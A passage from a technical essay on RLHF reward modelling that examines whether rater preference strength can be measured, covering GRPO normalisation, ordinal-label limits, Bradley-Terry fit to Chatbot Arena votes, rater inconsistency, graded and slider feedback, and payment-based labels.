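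GRPO still assumes a unit of reward, the spread of rewards on each prompt, and treats that spread as equally important on every prompt. A medical prompt where some replies are dangerous therefore has the same total weight as an email prompt where the replies differ slightly in tone.

### Whether to keep the division

Much of the debate about this step comes from mathematics and coding, where a checker marks each answer 0 or 1. Lambert describes Dr. GRPO, a 2025 proposal by Liu and others, which drops the division because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The marks on those questions have a small spread, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger. He adds that dropping the division also reduces the weight of hard questions that only one attempt solves, which may be the most useful ones to learn from. *Concise Reasoning via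 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage for such a question shrinks by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division does to the objective when rewards are 0 or 1. Without it, training raises the success rate p. With it, and with large groups, training raises

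2 × arcsin(√p)

On this scale, a one-point improvement on a question the model solves 5% of the time counts 2.3 times as much as one on a question it solves half the time. On Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems, the division raises the weight on very easy and very hard questions from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 simplified prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled.

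Statisticians use the arcsine scale because sampling noise is about the same everywhere on it, so equal steps are about equally easy to detect from a given number of attempts, much as on Fechner's scale. GRPO therefore brings back something like the JND, but as a measure of the model's progress instead of the rater's perception.

Results with rewards learned from human preferences mostly favour dropping the division by the spread of rewards. Li and colleagues model each reward as true quality plus noise. When the replies are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences. For example, rewards of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chat prompts with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. Dropping the division raised the Llama model's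 length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems marked 0 or 1. They trained only one model per method, and another AI model judged the chat replies, so the exact gain is uncertain.

That result is evidence against using the order alone, because a small reward gap apparently gave training useful information. But it doesn't show that reward gaps measure value, since a small gap would be just as useful if it meant only that raters could hardly tell the replies apart, which would make the order unreliable.

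Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the same choice for open-ended tasks in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They score replies on a written rubric, overall quality and explicit constraints, and switch the division off.

*GDPO* (2026) reports a case where dropping the division went badly. A small Qwen model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With the division, the model used the right format 76% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without it, the model never did, compared with 5% of the time before training. Average accuracy barely changed, at 29% instead of 30%. GDPO's own method, which normalises each reward separately before combining them, reached 81% on format. Adding several rewards together requires comparable units, which the order within each reward can't provide.

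### Trade-offs that the order can't settle

The main argument against relying on order is Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem, which shows that no training method using only ordinal labels can always find the developer's preferred model. An ordinal label here records a prompt, two replies and which reply is better. The theorem holds for any number of labels, even if all are correct.

It assumes a finite set of prompts and a finite set of replies. A model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over replies, and the developer can choose only from a limited set of feasible models, because training can't take the model anywhere it likes. (The penalty for drift is one such limit.) There is a single set of preferences, the developer's, so the theorem does not depend on disagreement between raters. Those preferences are over whole models, and they satisfy four conditions:

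- Completeness: the developer can compare any two models.
- Transitivity: if the developer prefers M to N and N to K, the developer prefers M to K.
- Continuity: tiny changes in a model's probabilities don't cause sudden jumps in how it ranks.
- Independence: if the developer prefers M to N, mixing both with the same third model in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference.

Together these conditions imply that the developer ranks models by their average reward, added up over prompts, for some reward function.

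The proof needs only two prompts, one asking for a drug dose and the other for an email. Training can produce two models: a careful one that gives the right dose and a clumsy email, and a polished one that gives a wrong dose and a good email. One possible developer runs a health service, and another runs an email app that blocks medical questions.

| | Gain from the right dose | Gain from the good email | Preferred model |
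|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 1 | Careful |
| Email app | 1 | 5 | Polished |

Both developers prefer the right dose and the good email, so their labels are identical. They must therefore get the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Blending the two models doesn't help, because each developer does best with a different one, unblended.

A single ranking of all replies to all prompts, as in Sun and colleagues' definition of order consistency, would sometimes determine which model has the higher total reward, but not always. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is right dose, good email, wrong dose, clumsy email. Rewards of 10, 9, 5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0. With the first set, the polished model (good email, wrong dose) totals 14 and the careful model (right dose, clumsy email) totals 10. With the second, the careful model still totals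 10 but the polished model totals only 3.

According to a companion result in the same paper, two reward functions rank all models the same way only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ between prompts. GRPO's first step, subtracting the group mean, therefore does not change the ranking for ordinary rewards. Dividing by the spread multiplies each prompt's rewards by a different number, which can change which model comes out best.

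The theorem concerns the worst case. If one feasible model gives the best reply to every prompt, the order is enough to identify it, and a more capable model may face fewer conflicts between prompts. A method that weights every prompt equally might also do well if prompts don't differ much in importance. The theorem doesn't estimate how often the order leads to the wrong model or how bad the result is, so experiments would have to measure both. However, Whitfill and Slocum's DPO run showed that conflicts between prompts do occur.

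Bradley-Terry training is also an attempt to use a gap in the theorem. Whitfill and Slocum concede that in theory a developer could recover the sizes by asking for the same comparison many times and recording how often raters change their minds. But all this adds to the order is the choice rate, so the method works only if choice rates measure value.

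## Whether raters' choices behave as if they came from one scale

Choice rates can measure value only if they fit one scale. If they do, a rater who sees the same pair again should pick the better reply at about the same rate, and the gaps between replies should add up, so that the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The gaps nearly add up in public votes on chatbots, but those votes pool many people and prompts. There is less evidence on single raters who judge the same thing twice, and it is harder to interpret.

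### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested additivity on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and used the largest group of models connected by those pairs. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, or about 200 votes per pair.

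The test measures how much of the voting pattern no Bradley-Terry scale could produce. Suppose the log-odds favour A over B by 0.5, B over C by 0.5, and A over C by 0.7. On a Bradley-Terry scale the last number should be 1.0. The closest scale spreads the error of 0.3 over the three pairs and gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so it misses each pair by 0.1. The cyclic share compares the squared misses with the squared log-odds:

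(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.7²) = 0.03 / 0.99 = 3%

Xing does the same for all 74 pairs, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. A scale for 32 models has 31 adjustable gaps, which leaves 43 degrees of freedom to test the fit.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of that is chance, because 200 votes only estimate a choice rate. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured the share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. Under the model, the probability of a share as high as the real one was 0.008. No single loop of three models stands out, so the evidence comes from all the loops together.

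Xing concludes that no scalar score could have generated these votes. But the test adds up log-odds, so it rejects only scores that determine choice rates through the logistic curve. Using the normal curve instead would hardly change the result, because the choice rates in the data go no higher than about 86%, and the two curves are nearly the same up to that rate.

### A small misfit

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scale loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a model that reproduces every choice rate exactly. Part of that loss is again due to chance, and Xing estimates the real misfit at about 0.0013 bits. For comparison, the outcome of an even contest carries one bit.

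Near 50%, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points, or 0.08 of a JND. The scale might predict an even split where voters really split 52 to 48. For a pair at 75%, the same loss would mean estimating a gap of one JND as roughly 0.9 or 1.1. The model fails an exact test, as almost any simple model does with enough data, but its errors are very small. Few developers would notice them, because measuring a single pair's rate to within two points would take about 2,400 votes.

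But a small average misfit could still hide large errors on particular kinds of comparison. The critics' best example was a pair of near-identical replies, one with a typo. Such pairs must be rare on Chatbot Arena, where models write their replies independently. Xing's scale also scores whole models rather than single replies, and averaging over many prompts smooths out oddities in individual comparisons. The votes are therefore better evidence for a scale of models than for a scale of the replies that a reward model has to score.

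### Ties

Voters declared a tie in 31% of the contests. Suppose 100 people vote on a pair: 40 choose A, 29 choose B and 31 declare a tie. If a researcher drops the ties, A has 58% of the votes and leads by 0.32 in log-odds. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A has 55.5% and leads by 0.22.

Counting ties as half wins weakens Xing's result. The p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when Xing also includes pairs with fewer votes. When Xing drops ties, the result is significant whether pairs need at least 50 votes (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). The evidence against an exact scale therefore depends partly on how ties should be counted.

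Xing's explanation is that ties dilute the pattern with uninformative labels. But ties may be some of the most useful votes for measuring a just-noticeable difference, since a tie is the natural answer when a difference is below the voter's threshold. If two pairs both split 60 to 40 among decisive voters, but one has 10% ties and the other has 50%, dropping the ties gives both pairs the same gap. However, voters might also declare a tie because both replies are bad, or because reading them properly would take too long.

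### What pooling can create or hide

Xing acknowledges that loops could come from pooling prompts and people instead of from uneven attention. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half are casual chat. On coding, model A leads both B and C by 3 in log-odds, and B and C are equal. On chat, A and B are equal, and both lead C by 3. Voters follow Bradley-Terry exactly on each kind of prompt. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but A actually beats C 95% of the time.

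Pooling people can produce loops too, as in the snack experiment, where a mixture of firm tastes broke the scale.

Pooling votes can also hide cycles in individual raters' preferences. Suppose Ana picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, while Ben has the same preferences in reverse. Neither rater's choices fit a single scale, but their pooled votes split 50 to 50 on every pair, which perfectly fits a scale that rates all three replies equally. So the Arena result can't show whether any individual voter's choices fit one scale, and it couldn't have shown this even if the pooled votes had fit one perfectly.

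The votes are also old for this field. The models include 2023 versions of GPT-4, so the data provide little evidence of whether voters can still tell today's strongest models apart.

### Inconsistency and disagreement

Measuring a rater's just-noticeable difference (JND) requires knowing how inconsistent that rater's own choices are. Disagreement between raters can produce the same pooled choice rates as inconsistency within raters, so telling them apart requires asking the same rater to judge the same pair again. The table shows three hypothetical crowds that each pick A over B 75% of the time.

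| Crowd | Two different raters agree | One rater agrees with an earlier choice | Each rater's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1 JND |
| Half pick A 95% of the time, half 55% | 62.5% | 70.5% | 2.7 or 0.2 JNDs |
| Three quarters always pick A, the rest always B | 62.5% | 100% | No finite estimate |

A dataset with one judgment per rater can't distinguish these crowds. A single repeat can, if enough raters give one. If P is the crowd's choice rate and V is the variance of the individual raters' rates, then

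agreement between raters = P² + (1 − P)²

agreement with oneself = P² + (1 − P)² + 2V

Half the difference between the two agreement rates is therefore the variance due to lasting differences between people. This assumes that a rater's second choice is independent of the first. Raters who remember their earlier answer will look more consistent than they are.

### Raters who judge the same thing twice

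In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before combining them. They start from survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. They accept that choosing between two concrete replies is often easier than answering such questions, especially when one reply is clearly better.

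Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains only prompts, which raters in the United States scored from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers paired items that had similar prompts and were scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By that rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

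These percentages are not test-retest error rates. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently. The 15-point limit is also about one standard deviation of a rater's typical shift in score, so about 32% of shifts would exceed it anyway if they followed a normal curve.

The strictest comparison includes only the 44 cases in which the same person scored the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differ by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person gave a standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no preference to report, and another 14 to preferences made up on the spot, such as one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer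 about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These categories are based on the researchers' own interpretation of each case.

The 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed. Calculating a test-retest rate would also require the number of identical replies that raters scored alike. A change in scores also may not change which reply a rater prefers. For example, a rater in a harsh mood might score two replies 10 and 5 instead of 90 and 85, but would still prefer the first.

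Inconsistency is not in itself a point against the JND, which can't be measured without it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, that can be a real but weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. The trouble starts when the variation follows something other than value. In PluriHarms they found three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, and 16.7% of the 281 paired scores differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, the average scores were nearly equal, at 48 and 49, though 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30. That looks like noise. For two requests to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording moved raters in a common direction. A reward model fitted to such judgments would learn the wording effect as if it were value. (Only one researcher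 decided which prompts were equivalent, and the raters may have seen a real difference.)

### Checking the effect on harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They ranked raters by inconsistency without using repeated judgments. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance in random groups of that rater's scores.

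This ratio mostly measures how far a rater distinguishes between prompts on the same theme. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about finance 10 has zero variance within each theme, and so counts as perfectly consistent. A rater who gives a question about gun safes 5 and a request to build a bomb 95 gets a high ratio, even if they would repeat those scores exactly. The more "consistent" raters also gave higher harm scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. It might just as well mean that raters who distinguish carefully between prompts judge more of them harmless.

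The 13 points are the difference between the average score of the more consistent half of the raters and that of the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size and score the same prompts, removing either half moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

It is harder to tell how the 18.6% was calculated. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which 17 prompts change their majority label when the panels come only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 when they come only from the inconsistent half. If the percentage is based on the sum of these, the 28 flips would imply about 150 prompts, and keeping only consistent raters would flip about 11% of them. Using a random half of the raters would also flip some close cases, so only flips beyond that number could be attributed to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters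 in this way would improve a reward model.

### How many raters an item needs

More raters per item would help with a different problem, detecting small differences between AI systems. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers compared two simulated AI systems with human ratings, knowing that one system was slightly worse, and varied the number of items and raters to see when a statistical test would reliably find the difference. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten.

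Korn and Welty recommend using a rating budget for more items if the developer wants to know the majority verdict, and for more raters on each item if the goal is to learn the range of opinion. With the right split, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that one rating on each of many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many.

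Those numbers rise when the simulation accounts for the same people rating many items. If five people each rate 200 items, the 1,000 ratings reflect only five people's habits. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. One dataset has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. On a measure that compares the spread of answers, the best number of raters per conversation in a budget of 1,000 ratings rose from 40 to 100. For toxic comments on social media, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total budget rose from 500 ratings to 1,000. In both cases the worse system had 30% of its responses randomly altered, so detecting a subtler difference would take more ratings.

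These figures show how many people are needed to represent a crowd. If a hundred people each judge a pair once, their choices give a good estimate of the crowd's choice rate, but they can't be used to estimate any one person's just-noticeable difference (JND).

### An experiment with repeated judgments

To measure one rater's scale, a researcher has to ask the same rater about the same pair many times. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating a choice rate between 30% and 70% to within ten points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required. They consider that an unacceptable workload for a whole training set. Even ten points is a wide margin, since a rate known only to be between 65% and 85% puts the gap anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 JNDs.

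An experiment on a few replies needs a more manageable number of judgments. Five replies to one prompt make ten pairs, and a scale for them has four gaps to estimate, which leaves six choice rates to test it. At 100 judgments per pair, each rater makes 1,000 judgments. The replies should include some that are nearly identical, such as a warm reply with and without a typo, and others that differ in tone, detail and accuracy. The researcher should analyse each rater separately, offer a tie option in some sessions, and compare early sessions with late ones to check whether the choice rates are stable.

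A hundred judgments per pair would be enough to detect the failure that critics predict. In the earlier typo example, the log-odds around the loop of three replies sum to 3.8 rather than zero, a gap of about five standard errors. A misfit as small as the one in the Arena votes would take around 700 judgments per pair to detect in a single loop, but it would matter much less.

The main practical obstacle is that a rater who recognises a pair may just repeat the earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 other items between repeats and using separate sessions where possible. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. Two judgments per item are too few to measure the rate for each pair, but across the whole dataset they could separate raters' own inconsistency from disagreement between raters. Developers could collect these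 repeats during ordinary labelling work.

AI judges avoid the memory problem if each call starts afresh. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs of replies 12 times each and sorted the pairs by the gap between their reward model scores. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, fewer than 40% of the pairs got a unanimous verdict, and nearly 40% split 9 to 3 or closer. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, more than half were unanimous. Consistency rose with the fitted gap, as it should if the choices come from a common scale, but GPT-4's consistency can't be used as a substitute for a human rater's. If human raters' choices added up even for nearly identical replies, the JND would have passed its hardest test as a unit for one person. If they added up only for other replies, developers could still use the unit for replies that differ in similar ways, but not to compare a typo with a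 change of tone.

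## Whether stated strength of preference agrees with choices

A developer can ask raters how much better one reply is instead of inferring the size of the difference from choice rates. If discriminability measures value, a pair of replies two JNDs apart should get a stronger rating than a pair one JND apart, and on a scale with equal units the rating should be twice as strong. Critics expect ratings and choice rates to disagree about obvious spelling errors, because nearly every rater would pick the corrected reply but call it only slightly better.

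Research on brightness offers a precedent, where counting just-noticeable differences and asking people for numbers gave the same order but different sizes. Most work on AI replies uses stated strength of preference to train better reward models and doesn't compare it with choice rates for the same pairs, so its evidence is less direct.

### Turning grades into reward gaps

A graded comparison might use the grades "negligibly better", "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have trained on such grades.

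The developers of Llama 2, an earlier Meta language model, subtracted a fixed margin m from the reward gap:

loss = ln (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)))

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker grades. Without a margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of 0.5 when the two rewards are equal. A margin of 3 raises that to 0.95, and it doesn't fall back to 0.5 until the gap reaches 3.

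HelpSteer2, which presents a dataset of graded comparisons, multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. Other work has used soft labels, which replace each grade with a choice rate (such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%) that the reward model is trained to match.

These methods can give very different gaps for the same data. Suppose 75 raters pick A and 25 pick B, and all 100 use the same grade, whichever reply they prefer. The fitted gaps are then:

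| Grade that everyone uses | Fixed margin | Weighted loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3.70 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Better | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1.78 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Negligibly better | 1.10 | no weight given | 0.30 |

When raters on both sides state the same strength of preference, the weighted loss gives the same reward gap as the unweighted loss, because the weight multiplies the votes on both sides equally. But if 75 raters call A slightly better and 25 call B significantly better, 75 votes with a weight of 1 balance 25 votes with a weight of 3, and the gap is zero. One strong preference counts as three weak ones only because the developers chose those weights.

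A margin can come from a model instead of raters. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, computes the margin from the probabilities that the model's own text generator gives to the two replies, so it reflects the model's confidence rather than how strongly anyone prefers one reply.

### Defining a grade as a choice rate

According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded the comparisons with the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping all the grades and giving each one a numerical meaning, for example by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the reply. "Slightly better" would then equal one JND, by the usual 75% threshold.

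The method assumes that raters' labels average out to the true share. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and raters can answer only "same" (50%) or "better" (100%), the assumption holds when 40% of raters answer "same" and 60% answer "better". The paper compares this averaging to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, labels closer to the true share make a reward model less prone to fit noise than plain choices do. In their experiments, using finer grades and including some ties each made reward models more accurate.

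But the definition guarantees that stated strength agrees with choice rates, so the agreement can't be evidence that either one measures value. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply without the spelling error, so a rater who follows the instruction must give the correction the top grade, the same grade as the safe medical advice. Without the instruction, the rater might have graded the two improvements differently, and a developer would want to know that difference.

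### Learned cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues let the data determine what each grade means. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The reward gap between two replies lies somewhere on a line, and cut-points divide the line into grades. The formula is

P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(k) − gap)))

where c(k) is the cut-point between grade k and the next one up. The reward model learns the gaps and the cut-points together. HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3 have seven grades, from −3 to +3, so there are six cut-points.

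The top three grades might be "slightly better", "better" and "much better", with cut-points at 0.5, 1.5 and 4 and matching negative cut-points for the other reply. When the gap is 2, about 50% of raters would say "better", 20% "slightly better" and 12% "much better". The rest would see no difference or prefer the other reply.

With these cut-points, "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 4, and "much better" covers gaps above 4. The difference between "better" and "much better" has no fixed size. Two pairs with those grades might have gaps of 3.9 and 4.1, or of 1.6 and 50. But a developer who codes the grades as 1, 2 and 3 treats every step as one unit. Whitfill and Slocum object to five-point ratings for the same reason, since a reply rated one isn't exactly a fifth as good as a reply rated five.

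Even so, grades can provide information that choices lack. If raters always call the spelling correction slightly better and the safe medical advice much better, the fitted gap is about 1 for the first and over 4 for the second, whereas Bradley-Terry would treat them alike. But the grades can't show whether the medical advice is worth 5 times as much or 500 times, because it would get the top grade either way.

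Ordinal regression still measures every gap and cut-point in units of the random variation in raters' grades. Like the JND, this unit requires that variation to be the same for every pair.

The data don't determine the unit of reward when every training example falls between the right cut-points. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, in this case, multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large cut-points to stop this, so the developer's choice of penalty sets the scale, as it does when choices are unanimous.

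### What the ordinal models achieve

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on each of the two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, giving twelve comparisons. Their best version, which gives "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" the same size, came first in seven. With Llama 3.1 trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for the fixed margin. With Zephyr trained on the same data, soft labels were ahead, at 80.7% against 76.8%.

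These benchmarks count how often a reward model scores the better reply higher, so they test only the order of the replies. One of the researchers' checks shows how little the RewardBench average depends on the size of the preferences in the training labels. When they shifted the labels by one grade, in some or all of the examples, the average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% because the cut-points moved to absorb the shift.

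Predicting the grade itself is a better test of size. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Random guessing among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the model has learned something about strength, but not much. Coming within one grade is easier, since a model that always guesses a middle grade might do it fairly often.

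The researchers also took reward models trained with the three older methods, froze them and fitted cut-points to their reward gaps. The resulting predictions matched the exact grade only 11% to 16% of the time. So rewards can rank replies fairly well and still predict poorly how strongly raters will grade the difference. A model trained on choices alone would have made this a cleaner test, because all three older methods used the grades in training.

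The ordinal model also made fewer errors on RewardBench than plain Bradley-Terry (282 versus 433), which is a real improvement. Its average error was smaller too, at 0.50 versus 3.83, but that difference is probably less impressive than it looks. Error size is measured in each model's own reward units, and the ordinal model has a penalty that limits its scale. Dividing all of Bradley-Terry's rewards by ten would reduce its average error to 0.38 without changing any rankings.

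Developers can also apply the ordered grades to single replies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each reply a probability for every rating on a finite scale. The chance that A beats B is the chance that A's rating is higher. If A is equally likely to get 4 or 6 and B always gets 5, A wins half the time, and would still do so if the 6 were a 60. Extra labels of good, normal or bad indicate which part of the scale a reply belongs in. These labels raised average accuracy across three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1 percentage point.

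### Sliders

A slider lets people indicate strength of preference on a continuous scale instead of in separate grades. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) tested one in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, using a robot that serves drinks. People watched two videos of the robot and moved the slider towards the one they preferred. The middle meant no preference, and each end meant a strong preference.

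People may differ in how soon they push the slider to the end, so the method estimates a saturation point for each person. Suppose the largest possible difference in value is 10. One person reaches the end of the slider at a difference of 5, and another only at 10. At a difference of 4, the first person moves the slider 80% of the way to the end and the second moves it 40%. Beyond the saturation point, the slider has the same problem as the top grade, since the first person gives the same answer for differences of 6 and 10.

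Wilde and colleagues ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people. In both, a model trained on ten of a person's slider answers predicted that person's later answers better than a model trained on ten choices, which included an "about equal" option. But the later answers were also given on sliders, which favours the slider model. Participants' ratings of the behaviour the robot finally learned did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found sliders harder to use than choices, and no more expressive.

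The answers were also noisy. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the typical error at 0.35 on a slider from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in their simulations. With an error that size, a person who means to put the slider halfway to one end might easily leave it near the middle or push it most of the way. Wilde and colleagues suggest that their model of the user may be wrong. People may have a sense of how much they prefer something but no stable rule for converting it into a slider position.

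### Asking what people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum measure strength of preference in money. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who made over 25,000 judgments on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. A labeller ranked the two replies, then entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse. The labellers estimated, without measuring, that this took 6 to 10% longer per item than a plain choice.

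The payment w then becomes the target for the reward gap. Training reduces

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

so an improvement worth $5 gets five times the gap of an improvement worth $1. In their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum apply the same squared error to DPO.

The payments for two labelled pairs, drawn at random from the high and low payments, look sensible. In the first pair, someone asks about common data structures, and the worse reply is a spreadsheet error message. A labeller valued getting the proper answer instead at 6.34. In the second, both replies explain "nuclear family" accurately, and the more formal and informative one is worth 0.13 more. The first improvement is therefore worth about 49 times as much as the second.

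Whitfill and Slocum argue that the payments contradict Bradley-Terry because the distribution of payments is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This argument doesn't work, because the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes how one rater's choices vary when the same pair comes up again, not how many large and small differences a dataset should contain. Bradley-Terry could be right about every pair even if a developer collected only near-ties, or only pairs in which one response is far worse than the other.

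In their second, more relevant comparison, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then used each model's reward gaps to predict payments on new pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on payments. They conclude that the payments contain information about preference strength that choices and Bradley-Terry do not capture.

That may be true, but a model trained to predict payments has an advantage even if the payment sizes are random. Suppose every payment is $1 or $3 at random, and both models always rank the better reply higher. The model trained on payments learns to predict $2 every time, so its average squared error is 1. If the model trained on choices gives every pair a gap of 4, its average squared error is 5. The first model's error is 80% lower, though its predictions contain no information about which improvements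 matter more. Whitfill and Slocum gave the payments the same overall spread as Bradley-Terry rewards, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Checking whether each model gives larger gaps to the pairs with larger payments would have been more informative.

### Whether the payments predict a better model

Whitfill and Slocum's best evidence comes from a small experiment that doesn't score the methods against the payments. Two models differed on only three prompts. A labeller compared the replies to each prompt, said how much each improvement was worth, and then said which model was better overall. If the labeller valued the first model's better replies on two prompts at $1 each, and the second model's better reply on the third at $5, counting wins would favour the first model, while adding up payments would favour the second.

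Over 401 trials, the method that used payments selected the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the method that used only choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, in which the payment method selected an acceptable model 44 times and the choice-only method 16 times. These counts add up to 60 because either model counted as correct when the labeller had no overall preference, which must have happened in about 12 of the 48 trials. Excluding those, the payment method was correct about 32 times and the choice-only method about 4 times.

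This also gives a first idea of how often order alone is insufficient, which the theorem about ordinal labels can't show. The two methods agreed 88% of the time in this setting. When they disagreed, the sizes usually mattered, and labellers could report them well enough to be useful. However, the same person gave the payments and the final verdict, and may have reached the verdict by adding up the payments. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be smaller.

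In one simulation, a reward model supplied the true values. Training on the exact differences between its scores for two replies gave a 50% higher average reward than training only on which reply it scored higher. This shows how much perfect information about how strongly one reply is preferred could help, but it doesn't show that people can provide that information.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each version's implied rewards ranked the preferred reply first.

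| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the critics' argument. The version trained on choices did better on style, while the version trained on payments did better on substance and on the pairs that labellers valued most. But both versions scored close to chance overall, and the results have no error bars. The results also depend heavily on the penalty weight. At 0.01, the two versions got 50% and 65% of pairs right, and at 0.25 both got 34%, which is below chance. The version trained on payments was ahead on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings,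 by 4 to 28 points. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Whether money has equal units

The labellers' payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor would be harmless because it would change only the unit. But if labellers exaggerated more on topics that sound important, such as medicine, prompts on those topics would get too much weight.

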